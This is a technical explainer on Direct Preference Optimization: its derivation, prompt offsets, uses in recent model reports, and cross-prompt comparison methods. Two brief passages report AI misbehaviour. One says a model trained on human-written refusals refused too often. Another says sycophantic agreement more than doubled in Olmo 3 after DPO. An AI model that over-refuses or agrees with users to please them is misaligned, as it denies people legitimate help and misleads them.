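# Direct Preference Optimization and what comparisons of answers to the same prompt leave out

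## How people's choices between answers train a language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these picks makes the model more likely to write the kind of answers people picked. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used for ChatGPT. From late 2023, developers used DPO to train Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and many other openly released models (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

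Critics object that choices between answers to the same prompt leave out much of what people value. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) says they often miss "the nuanced and multidimensional nature of human preferences". A choice does not show how much better the preferred answer was, which of its qualities decided the choice, or whether either answer was good. Training usually ignores who made the choice, and nobody asks the judge to compare answers to different prompts. How much these gaps matter depends on how training uses the choices.

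### The older route: a reward model and a penalty for drift

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model, and a response is the answer the model produces. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x.

RLHF starts from a policy that can already do the task because its developers trained it on well-written examples. They keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, for later use. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the rest of the procedure to summaries of forum posts.

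The researchers first asked labellers to read a post and two summaries of it and select the better summary. In such a comparison, the selected response is called the chosen response and the other is called the rejected response. Choices are useful for training because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Finally, the policy generated new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

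That last stage needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble its training data, and a policy free to chase high scores will wander away from them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r is the output of the reward model, π_ref is the reference model and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. In the main runs, β was 0.05, so a summary ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model lost 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty also makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of response.

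DPO has the same goal and penalty, but it trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

### From rewards to choices: the Bradley-Terry model

Both routes need a rule that connects rewards, which nobody can observe, with choices, which people actually make. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ for prompt x as

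P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ] = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the better response wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and with a gap of 3, about 95 percent. Chess ratings rest on the same curve, and a gap of 1 corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

Researchers fit a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 point higher than the other's, and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to each changes neither, and a reward of 2 means nothing by itself.

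The curve describes real choices fairly well on average. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) sorted pairs of responses by reward gap and counted how often people had preferred the response with the higher score. For reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness, the counts followed the curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scored response a little more often than the models predicted. But this check pools all the judges, so it can't show how they differ. If judges split 73 to 27 on a pair, they could all lean mildly the same way, or a firm majority could disagree with a firm minority, and the fitted reward gap would be 1 in either case. Some patterns of choice also can't be reproduced by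 any set of rewards.

### Two datasets that recur

Much of the research on DPO and competing methods uses two collections of human choices, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Both are old for the field, but little newer data of this kind is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

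The OpenAI collection, released by Stiennon and colleagues, contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site where writers often add a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). About two thirds of the posts in the underlying dataset deal with relationships. Labellers had instructions to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and matched its style. Qualities earlier in that list generally counted for more, but there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another. Labellers also recorded their confidence on a 9-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which summary they preferred.

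Bai and colleagues built Anthropic's collection by having crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two possible replies at each turn. In one part, the workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the reply they didn't pick counts as the better one. Their paper lists about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness, and Rafailov and colleagues say the dataset they used contains 170,000 dialogues.

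Bai and colleagues deliberately let workers use their own intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

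### Win rates

Researchers usually compare training methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to a baseline response. When the task is summarizing Reddit posts, the baseline is normally the summary the original poster wrote. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human choices reached a win rate of 61 percent, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Part of such an advantage can come from length. The models trained on choices wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points.

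The result of a comparison also depends on who judges it and how the question is worded. Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of people for most of their evaluations, and checked the substitution by having both compare summaries from DPO with summaries from RLHF. Human judges preferred the DPO summaries 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47 percent of the time when the researchers asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54 percent when they also asked which was more concise. Since this change in wording moved the result by 7 points and reversed the winner, gaps of 3 to 5 points between methods, which are common in this literature, deserve caution.

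### Comparing within a prompt and across prompts

All the labels in these two datasets come from same-prompt comparisons, in which a judge decides which of two responses to one prompt is better. Some papers call the result a conditional ranking. For example, a labeller might choose between two summaries of a Reddit post in the OpenAI collection, in which a 20-year-old who is nervous about a first date at the beach asks for tips. One summary mentions that this is the writer's first date ever and that the pair will cycle there. The other mentions only that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago.

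In a cross-prompt comparison, a judge looks at responses to two different prompts and decides which response serves its own prompt better. Papers also call this a joint preference. Bansal and colleagues give the example of someone browsing product reviews, who will probably prefer an accurate, detailed review of a camera to a vague, incoherent review of a film. The judgement is easy even though the camera and the film have little in common. The same person could also judge whether the summary of the beach post represents its post better than a summary of another post represents that one.

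The two kinds of comparison differ only in what the judge looks at. In both, the judge considers two responses and records one label.

### Four meanings of "multidimensional"

Critics who say that same-prompt comparisons miss the several dimensions of people's preferences may mean any of four things. These need to be separated because they have different causes: the shared prompt, the reduction of a judgement to one binary label, or the use of a single reward to explain all the labels. The relevant training methods, annotation studies and theorems each test one or more of the four.

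A single judge may weigh several criteria, such as accuracy, safety or brevity. The labellers of Reddit summaries had six to consider. If one summary was more accurate and the other clearer, their label showed which one they preferred but not why. Criteria can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. Comparing answers to different prompts would also leave out the judge's reasons, because it reduces all the criteria to one label.

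Critics may also mean that the weights of the criteria change with the prompt. Accuracy matters more in an answer about drug doses than in a birthday poem, where charm might matter most. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal judgement using a list of qualities and a list of weights, both of which depend on the prompt and the two responses being compared. Same-prompt comparisons can capture much of this because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. A reward model trained on enough comparisons about medicine and enough about poems can learn to score them differently. Weights that change from one pair to the next under the same prompt are harder to capture, because a single score per response may then fail to fit the choices.

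Comparisons can also leave out strength, which is how much better one response is than the other, and level, which is how good a response is in absolute terms. Strength is lost when researchers turn graded answers into binary labels, as they did with both datasets. Collecting several votes on each pair would recover some of it, since a lopsided vote implies a large reward gap. But Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one label per comparison in order to cover more pairs, so the reward model has to infer strength from similar cases. Level is lost because the comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Two excellent answers produce one winner and one loser, and so do two terrible ones; Lambert points out that the chosen response may simply be the less incorrect of the two. Comparing losers from different prompts adds information that no number of same-prompt comparisons contains, though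 still only about which is better.

Finally, people may differ in what they prefer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) observes that standard training pools everyone's choices and fits one reward to them. It cites the PRISM dataset, whose 1,500 participants from 75 countries wanted different things from a model. Ordinary DPO likewise assumes that all annotators share the same preferences, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) warns that this biases the model towards the majority's preferences. A small group can also supply most of a dataset. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80 percent of the data.

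*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) puts agreement between annotators at 63 to 73 percent across the Anthropic dialogues, OpenAI's summaries and the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and attributes most of the disagreement to genuine differences in preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that researchers can assume this. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, in which case they are answering different questions. Others may have no settled view and make one up on the spot. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from an agreement rate alone. At least for summaries, some of the disagreement seems easy to resolve, since the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time when they judged alone and about 95 percent of the time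 on comparisons they had discussed.

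## Direct Preference Optimization: why both answers must share a prompt

DPO can do without a reward model because a term that nobody can calculate cancels out. The short derivation by Rafailov and colleagues produces this term for each answer in a comparison. The two terms are equal, and so cancel, only if both answers respond to the same prompt. Same-prompt comparisons therefore leave out the information in that term.

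### The best policy under the penalty

The derivation starts from the penalised reward that RLHF and DPO both maximize. For one prompt x, this is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

over the responses y that the policy writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

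The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm. The expression above equals

−β · log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The product in the denominator is the reference model's probability for y, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products would make a policy themselves, except that they do not add up to one across all responses. Their sum is the normalising term:

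Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each product by this sum gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The goal now equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The policy does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The highest penalised reward any policy can reach on prompt x is therefore β · log Z(x). This value is high when the reference model can already answer the prompt well and low when all its likely answers are poor.

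This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Sampling some of those texts does not help much. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with β at 0.1 and rewards that follow a standard bell curve, a reasonable estimate of Z(x) takes about 10^40 samples. At that β, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's contribution by about 22,000, so a few very rare, high-reward responses dominate the sum.

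### How the normalising term cancels

DPO uses the formula backwards. Instead of starting from a reward and asking for the best policy, it starts from a policy and asks which reward would make that policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. It is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to x.

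Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice depends only on the gap between two rewards. For two responses to one prompt, the gap is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log[ π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β · log[ π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ]

and Z(x) has gone. For responses to two different prompts, the same subtraction gives

r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) = β · log[ π*(y₁|x₁) / π_ref(y₁|x₁) ] − β · log[ π*(y₂|x₂) / π_ref(y₂|x₂) ] + β · log Z(x₁) − β · log Z(x₂)

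The last two terms measure how much better the best attainable result is on one prompt than on the other. This difference can be any size, and a method that trains on cross-prompt comparisons must either learn it or ignore it. The rule that both answers must share a prompt therefore comes from a computational difficulty, not from any finding that people cannot judge across prompts.

### The loss and what it does to the policy

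To get a training method, Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in the place of π*. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β · log[ π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ] − β · log[ π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in the place of the reward model's output. Training takes a fixed list of comparisons, the policy and the frozen reference model, and the policy does not have to write anything while it learns. The researchers set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts.

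At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every comparison is 0.69. Each training step then moves the network's weights in the direction

β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · [ ∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x) ]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in front of the bracket scales this change. It begins at 0.5. If the chosen response already leads by 3 points of implicit reward, the factor falls to 0.05, and if it trails by 3, the factor rises to 0.95, so training concentrates on the comparisons the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model degenerated, and its summary of one Reddit post was little more than the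 word "when" repeated.

The factor also explains how DPO can learn strength of preference. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 73 prefer the first. Their labels push the gap up and the other 27 push it down. The size of each push depends on the current gap, so the two sides balance at a gap of about 1, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 73 percent chance that the first response wins. If each pair has only one label, no opposing label pushes the gap down, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the end of training, or the influence of other comparisons on the same network, limits the gap.

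### Prompt offsets and equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a prompt offset, meaning an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a particular tax question and subtracting 2 from the reward of every answer to a particular request for a birthday poem produces an equivalent reward function. Reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets form an equivalence class, and the paper proves two lemmas about such classes.

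Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an offset f(x), which depends on the prompt and not the answer. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices between answers to the same prompt (Lemma 1), because the offset cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Collecting more same-prompt comparisons therefore cannot reveal the offset. Ranking more than two answers to a prompt doesn't help either, because the lemma also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings.

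Equivalent rewards also have the same best policy (Lemma 2). In the formula for π*, the offset f(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so it cancels again. The offset therefore cannot be inferred from the comparisons, and the best policy does not depend on it.

The implicit reward is a definite number for each response, so it must still include some offset. The paper shows that every equivalence class contains exactly one reward that can be written as β · log(policy/reference), provided that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. This is the reward for which Z(x) equals one on every prompt. DPO thus sets the offset by requiring the policy's probabilities to add up to one, regardless of how good the answers to the prompt are. An implicit reward measures how a response compares with what the reference model would otherwise have written for the same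 prompt.

### An example with two prompts

Suppose β = 1 and there are two prompts, A and B. Each prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The answers to A are good, with true rewards of 3 and 2. The answers to B are poor, with true rewards of 0 and −1.

| Response | True reward | Probability under the best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
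| A, better answer | 3 | 0.731 | 0.38 |
| A, worse answer | 2 | 0.269 | −0.62 |
| B, better answer | 0 | 0.731 | 0.38 |
| B, worse answer | −1 | 0.269 | −0.62 |

For prompt A, Z is 0.5 × (e³ + e²), or 13.74, and its logarithm is 2.62. For prompt B, Z is 0.5 × (e⁰ + e⁻¹), or 0.68, and its logarithm is −0.38. Subtracting these logarithms from the true rewards gives the implicit rewards in the last column. Since the better answer's true reward is one point higher than the worse answer's on both prompts, the policy gives the better answer the same probability on both.

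Suppose someone compares A's worse answer with B's better one. The true rewards are 2 and 0, so if the Bradley-Terry curve also holds across prompts, A's answer wins with probability 0.881. The implicit rewards are −0.62 and 0.38, and their gap of −1 implies a probability of only 0.269, which wrongly makes B's answer the likely winner. The implicit gap omits log Z(A) − log Z(B), which is 2.62 + 0.38 = 3. Adding this to −1 restores the true gap of 2.

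### Whether the lost offset matters

The policy in the example is exactly right for a language model, which has to answer whatever prompt it is given. Someone who sends prompt B needs the better of B's two answers. The answers to prompt A are better still, but they are no use to that person.

RLHF has no advantage here either. Its reward model learns from the same comparisons, so the offset it assigns to each prompt depends on how the network happens to generalize. Rafailov and colleagues point out that large differences in these offsets between prompts can make reinforcement learning updates noisy and training unstable, although the best policy stays the same. Earlier projects corrected for this by subtracting the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt, as a rough estimate of the normalising term, but DPO doesn't need this correction.

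But the argument that the offset is harmless relies on the idealized assumptions that the comparisons determine the reward of every possible response up to an offset, and that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses to any prompt.

Real datasets often have two judged responses per prompt, out of a practically endless number of possible ones. Suppose that β is 1, that the reference model gives each of the two a probability of 0.01, and that the right gap between them is 1. A policy that gives them 0.02 and 0.0074 has this gap, and so does one that gives them 0.001 and 0.00037. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, but under the second, most of the pair's original probability has moved to responses nobody has judged. This could not happen in the two-prompt example, because there were no other responses.

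Matrenok and colleagues argue that, in practice, methods that learn from differences often lower the probabilities of both responses, shifting probability to text unlike anything in the data. If both responses are better than what the model currently writes, lowering the probability of even one is a mistake. If the reward and Z(x) were known, each response could have its own target.

Their method, QRPO, avoids the impossible sum by changing the reward. It replaces each response's score with a percentile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z always equals β · (exp(1/β) − 1), and training can use one response at a time. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model passed 20.9 percent of tests on average before this training, 30.2 percent after DPO and 32.7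 percent after QRPO. The lead over DPO is modest, given error margins of 1.4 points for DPO and 1.0 for QRPO.

QRPO does not recover the offset, though. A percentile compares a response with others to the same prompt, so the better answers to A and B would both get the top percentile. The percentile does show where a response ranks within its prompt, which a single pair can't determine. At least some of the trouble with scarce data can therefore be remedied without comparing answers across prompts.

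The other assumption is that the policy can fit each prompt separately. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts, and a network too small to fit them all must do worse on some. The offset still does not change which policy scores best under the penalised goal, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total. But minimising the DPO loss no longer reliably produces that policy. And if the developers would rather protect the prompts on which answers are already bad, they can't identify those prompts from same-prompt labels.

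The clearest harm comes from using implicit rewards as absolute scores. A developer might score responses to different prompts with a DPO-trained model and keep those above zero as training examples for the next model. In the two-prompt case, this rule keeps B's better answer, which has a true reward of 0, and discards A's worse answer, which has a true reward of 2. Picking the best of several responses to each prompt would avoid this error, because responses to the same prompt have the same offset.

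### The results that made DPO popular

The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards. In the most controlled experiment, a model continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was, and that score was the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved a higher reward for a given distance from the reference model than PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO did better even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

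With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. When the same two models summarized news articles, the win rates were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the dataset's chosen responses.

Convenience probably mattered as much as these margins. PPO generates new text throughout training and, as the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate expected reward. The core of DPO fits in about a dozen lines of code. DPO has not proved better in general, however. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later studies found that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if researchers tune it carefully and train on fresh samples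 from the policy.

### DPO in recent model reports

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-jp-4* that the developers of many leading models do not disclose how they train them, so the public record consists mostly of reports on open models. They trained their own Japanese and English models with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. This is the simplest recipe still in use. The fine-tuned model wrote four responses to each prompt, and another language model usually scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided that the best scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. This and a similar procedure for safety produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

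The judge's scores in this procedure record both level and strength, so a pair scored 10 and 2 differs from a pair scored 7 and 5. But once both pairs have passed the filter, the DPO loss treats them alike. The information is lost when the scores are converted into pairs, which standard DPO requires.

In this recipe, as is now common, no person compares the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, says that "the preference source is yours to choose." *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety, with a reward model scoring the responses for the writing tasks. It finds that DPO helps most where people can tell good answers from bad ones but cannot list what makes an answer good. When the developers used refusals written by people as the chosen responses to unsafe requests, the model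 refused too often and lost other abilities, so they switched to refusals the model had written itself.

*Olmo 3* (2025) goes further and uses no judge for its reasoning models. For 200,000 prompts, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better. The developers had found that further imitating the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but contrasting them with bad responses improved it. In the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on a coding test from 67.8 to 75.1. A score for following precise instructions fell from 77.9 to 75.9, before reinforcement learning raised it to 88.2.

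Labels of this kind have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with the user in order to please, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged than after training only on the pairs of strong and weak responses. A plausible reason is that labeling the larger model's response as the better one rewards every difference between the two models, in manner as well as reasoning.

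The recipe does not always transfer either. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applied DPO with Olmo 3's pairs to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of its network, and accuracy fell. With the mechanisms that spread work evenly across those parts switched off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved the model's reasoning.

Other developers combine DPO with reinforcement learning, in either order. *Thomson* (2026) describes one round of DPO to bring an existing model's values into line with a written constitution, and two more to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Its developers skipped a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because such a stage tends to make models lose existing abilities. The reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026) go through reinforcement learning first and DPO last, to refine how they converse.

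*Ministral 3* uses an online version of DPO, which generates its comparisons during training. The policy still writes both responses to the same prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. The loss then weights both possible outcomes by that probability. An estimate of 73 percent has the same effect as the 73 votes out of 100 above, so this version keeps the reward model's estimate of how strong the preference is. *Ministral 3* reports that this version matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

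Other projects have replaced DPO with different methods. *Apertus* (2025) uses QRPO, which did about as well as DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and better on one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's Nemotron models rely on reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two stages with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, followed by RLHF to improve the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) puts RLHF before training on tool use and software tasks. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent projects to build reasoning models had left out preference training. *What Broke & Why* similarly recommends going straight from a ready-made chat model to reinforcement learning in most cases, and adding DPO for an agent that has to talk to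 users.

Much of this reinforcement learning uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The scores can be graded rather than binary, but subtracting the average removes the prompt offset just as DPO's subtraction does. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, whether all are right or all are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so *Olmo 3* discards such groups.

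## Joint Preference Optimization: people compare answers to different prompts

DPO requires both answers to share a prompt only so that the normalising term cancels. Bansal and colleagues proposed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which drops this requirement. Judges compare answers to different prompts, and a modified DPO loss trains the policy on their decisions. The method appeared in 2024 as DOVE, and the final paper was published in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

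Bansal and colleagues claim that comparing answers to different prompts reveals dimensions of preference that same-prompt rankings do not show, and that models trained on these comparisons give better answers. Their experiments support the second claim more strongly than the first.

### The argument from context

The case for JPO starts from research on human decisions, which suggests that how much people value an option depends partly on the context in which they see it. Rankings from a single kind of context may therefore capture only part of their preferences.

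One of the studies behind this argument, *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* (Otto, Devine and colleagues, 2022), analysed 53,118 restaurant reviews by frequent Yelp users. It treated each review as a choice of that restaurant over others of the same type in the same neighbourhood, such as the pizza places in one part of Pittsburgh. The higher the average rating of the restaurants in such a set, the less often users went to the best-rated one, even after allowing for the gap in ratings between the top two. The same pattern appeared in 565,661 Yelp check-ins and 1.6 million orders on Deliveroo, a food delivery service. In a laboratory experiment with 62 participants, each extra star in the average rating of the alternatives lowered expected satisfaction with a given restaurant by about 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

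In this study, though, context means the other options on offer, not the question someone is trying to answer. All the restaurants in a set meet the same request, such as pizza nearby, so choosing among them resembles ranking several answers to one prompt. If people judge answers the same way, the value of an answer depends on the answer it is compared with. That would undermine the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one fixed reward, both in same-prompt and in cross-prompt comparisons.

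The restaurant study better supports a narrower argument. Otto and colleagues note that judging options relative to their surroundings helps people tell two poor options apart in one setting and two good ones in another. Judges who work this way can rank the answers to each prompt well, but we can't tell from their labels whether the answers are good. Comparing answers across prompts could provide that information.

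### How the researchers collected judgements

The answers came from the two familiar datasets: Reddit posts with two summaries each, and single requests for help from Anthropic's collection with two replies each. For the same-prompt labels, a judge compared the two answers to a prompt. For the cross-prompt labels, Bansal and colleagues picked one of a prompt's two answers at random and paired it with a randomly picked answer to another prompt.

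GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did most of the judging, making about 50,000 comparisons of both kinds for $100. The researchers showed it each pair twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, mostly from the United States and Canada, $720 for 2,000 comparisons, with two annotators judging and allowed to call a pair equal. Judges were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. For cross-prompt pairs, the researchers told the workers to judge which prompt the model had answered better.

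A practical advantage of this design is that it needs only one answer per prompt. The training set contained 11,800 Reddit posts, so one summary of each would allow about 70 million cross-prompt pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this could help with languages where it is hard to collect several answers to the same question.

In one example from the paper, an owner asks about a dog that keeps scratching but has no fleas. The annotator preferred a reply that says fleas are the most likely cause, mentions that there are many others and recommends a vet, over one that guesses dry skin and suggests a bath. In another example, someone asks for chili recipes. The annotator preferred a reply that offers to help and asks what kind of chili the person wants, over one that says it has no experience in cooking. The two rejected replies were then compared across prompts, and the one suggesting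 a bath won because it answered its question while the one about chili did not.

Bansal and colleagues point out that this last decision rested on accuracy, which the earlier explanations had not emphasized. But the annotator had already faulted the losing chili reply for claiming that it could not help. All three decisions fit a single scale of how well a reply meets the request, with the bath reply somewhere above the chili refusal. The new label does add the information that one of the two losers was much better than the other, which no same-prompt label contains. In the terms used earlier, this is information about level, not about a further criterion.

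### Whether judges agree across prompts

Cross-prompt labels are useful only if different judges tend to give the same ones. On same-prompt pairs, human annotators agreed about 69.5 percent of the time. For cross-prompt pairs, the paper's text reports 68 percent agreement, but its table gives 62 percent for summaries and 68.8 percent for dialogues, an average of 65.4 percent. The table is probably right, because its figures match the paper's overall average of 67.5 percent for both kinds of comparison.

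Switching to cross-prompt pairs therefore lowered agreement by 7 points on summaries and by little more than 1 point on dialogues. A likely reason is that a judge of summaries has to read two Reddit posts instead of one and hold both summaries to the same standard, whereas requests to a chatbot are often a single line.

In theory, these comparisons should be easier. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require a shared prompt. It also proves that, on average, rewards differ more between answers to different prompts than between answers to the same one, and larger gaps should produce fewer mistaken labels. But its experiments used simulated annotators, which don't have to work harder to keep two posts in mind. The human figures suggest that, for people, this extra effort at least cancels the benefit of the larger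 gaps.

### What happened when winners met losers

The same-prompt labels divide the answers into winners and losers, so the cross-prompt pairs fall into two groups. In some, both answers had won or both had lost. In others, a winner met a loser from a different prompt. The first version of the paper by Bansal and colleagues breaks the results down by dataset and judge:

| Answers and judge | Two winners or two losers: judge has a preference | Winner meets loser: winner preferred | Winner meets loser: loser preferred | Winner meets loser: tie |
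|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| Summaries, people | 73.8% | 41.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Dialogues, GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 54.5% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Dialogues, people | 77.9% | 57.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

When judges compared two winners or two losers, they preferred one of them 71 percent of the time on average. When they compared a winner with a loser, they preferred the loser 19 percent of the time, and the published paper counts another 28 percent as ties. These averages weight every row equally, although GPT-3.5 made about 48,000 of the judgements and people made about 1,000.

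Bansal and colleagues were surprised that the earlier winner did not win in nearly half of these comparisons. They conclude that how people perceive an answer depends on the context of the comparison, and that collecting preferences is therefore "a multifaceted phenomenon".

If all answers are judged on a single scale of quality, the 71 percent is unsurprising, because two winners from different prompts are seldom equally good. Labels from same-prompt comparisons don't record which winner is better. The annotators also disagreed often, so a clear preference is not necessarily a reliable one.

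### How many reversals a single scale predicts

An answer that lost on one prompt can beat an answer that won on another, because the winner had beaten only its own rival, which may have been terrible. Some of these reversals must occur even if every judge applies the same single scale without error, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose there are two answers to the prompt about the dog and two to the prompt about chili, and the quality of each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. The worse answer about the dog beats the better answer about chili only if both answers about the dog are better than both answers about chili. The best two of the four answers are equally likely to be any of six pairs, and only one of those pairs is the two answers about the dog. The loser on the dog prompt therefore beats the winner on the chili prompt 1 time in 6, or 16.7 percent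 of the time.

The observed share is 19 percent of all comparisons, or 27 percent excluding ties. Ordinary complications are enough to explain the gap.

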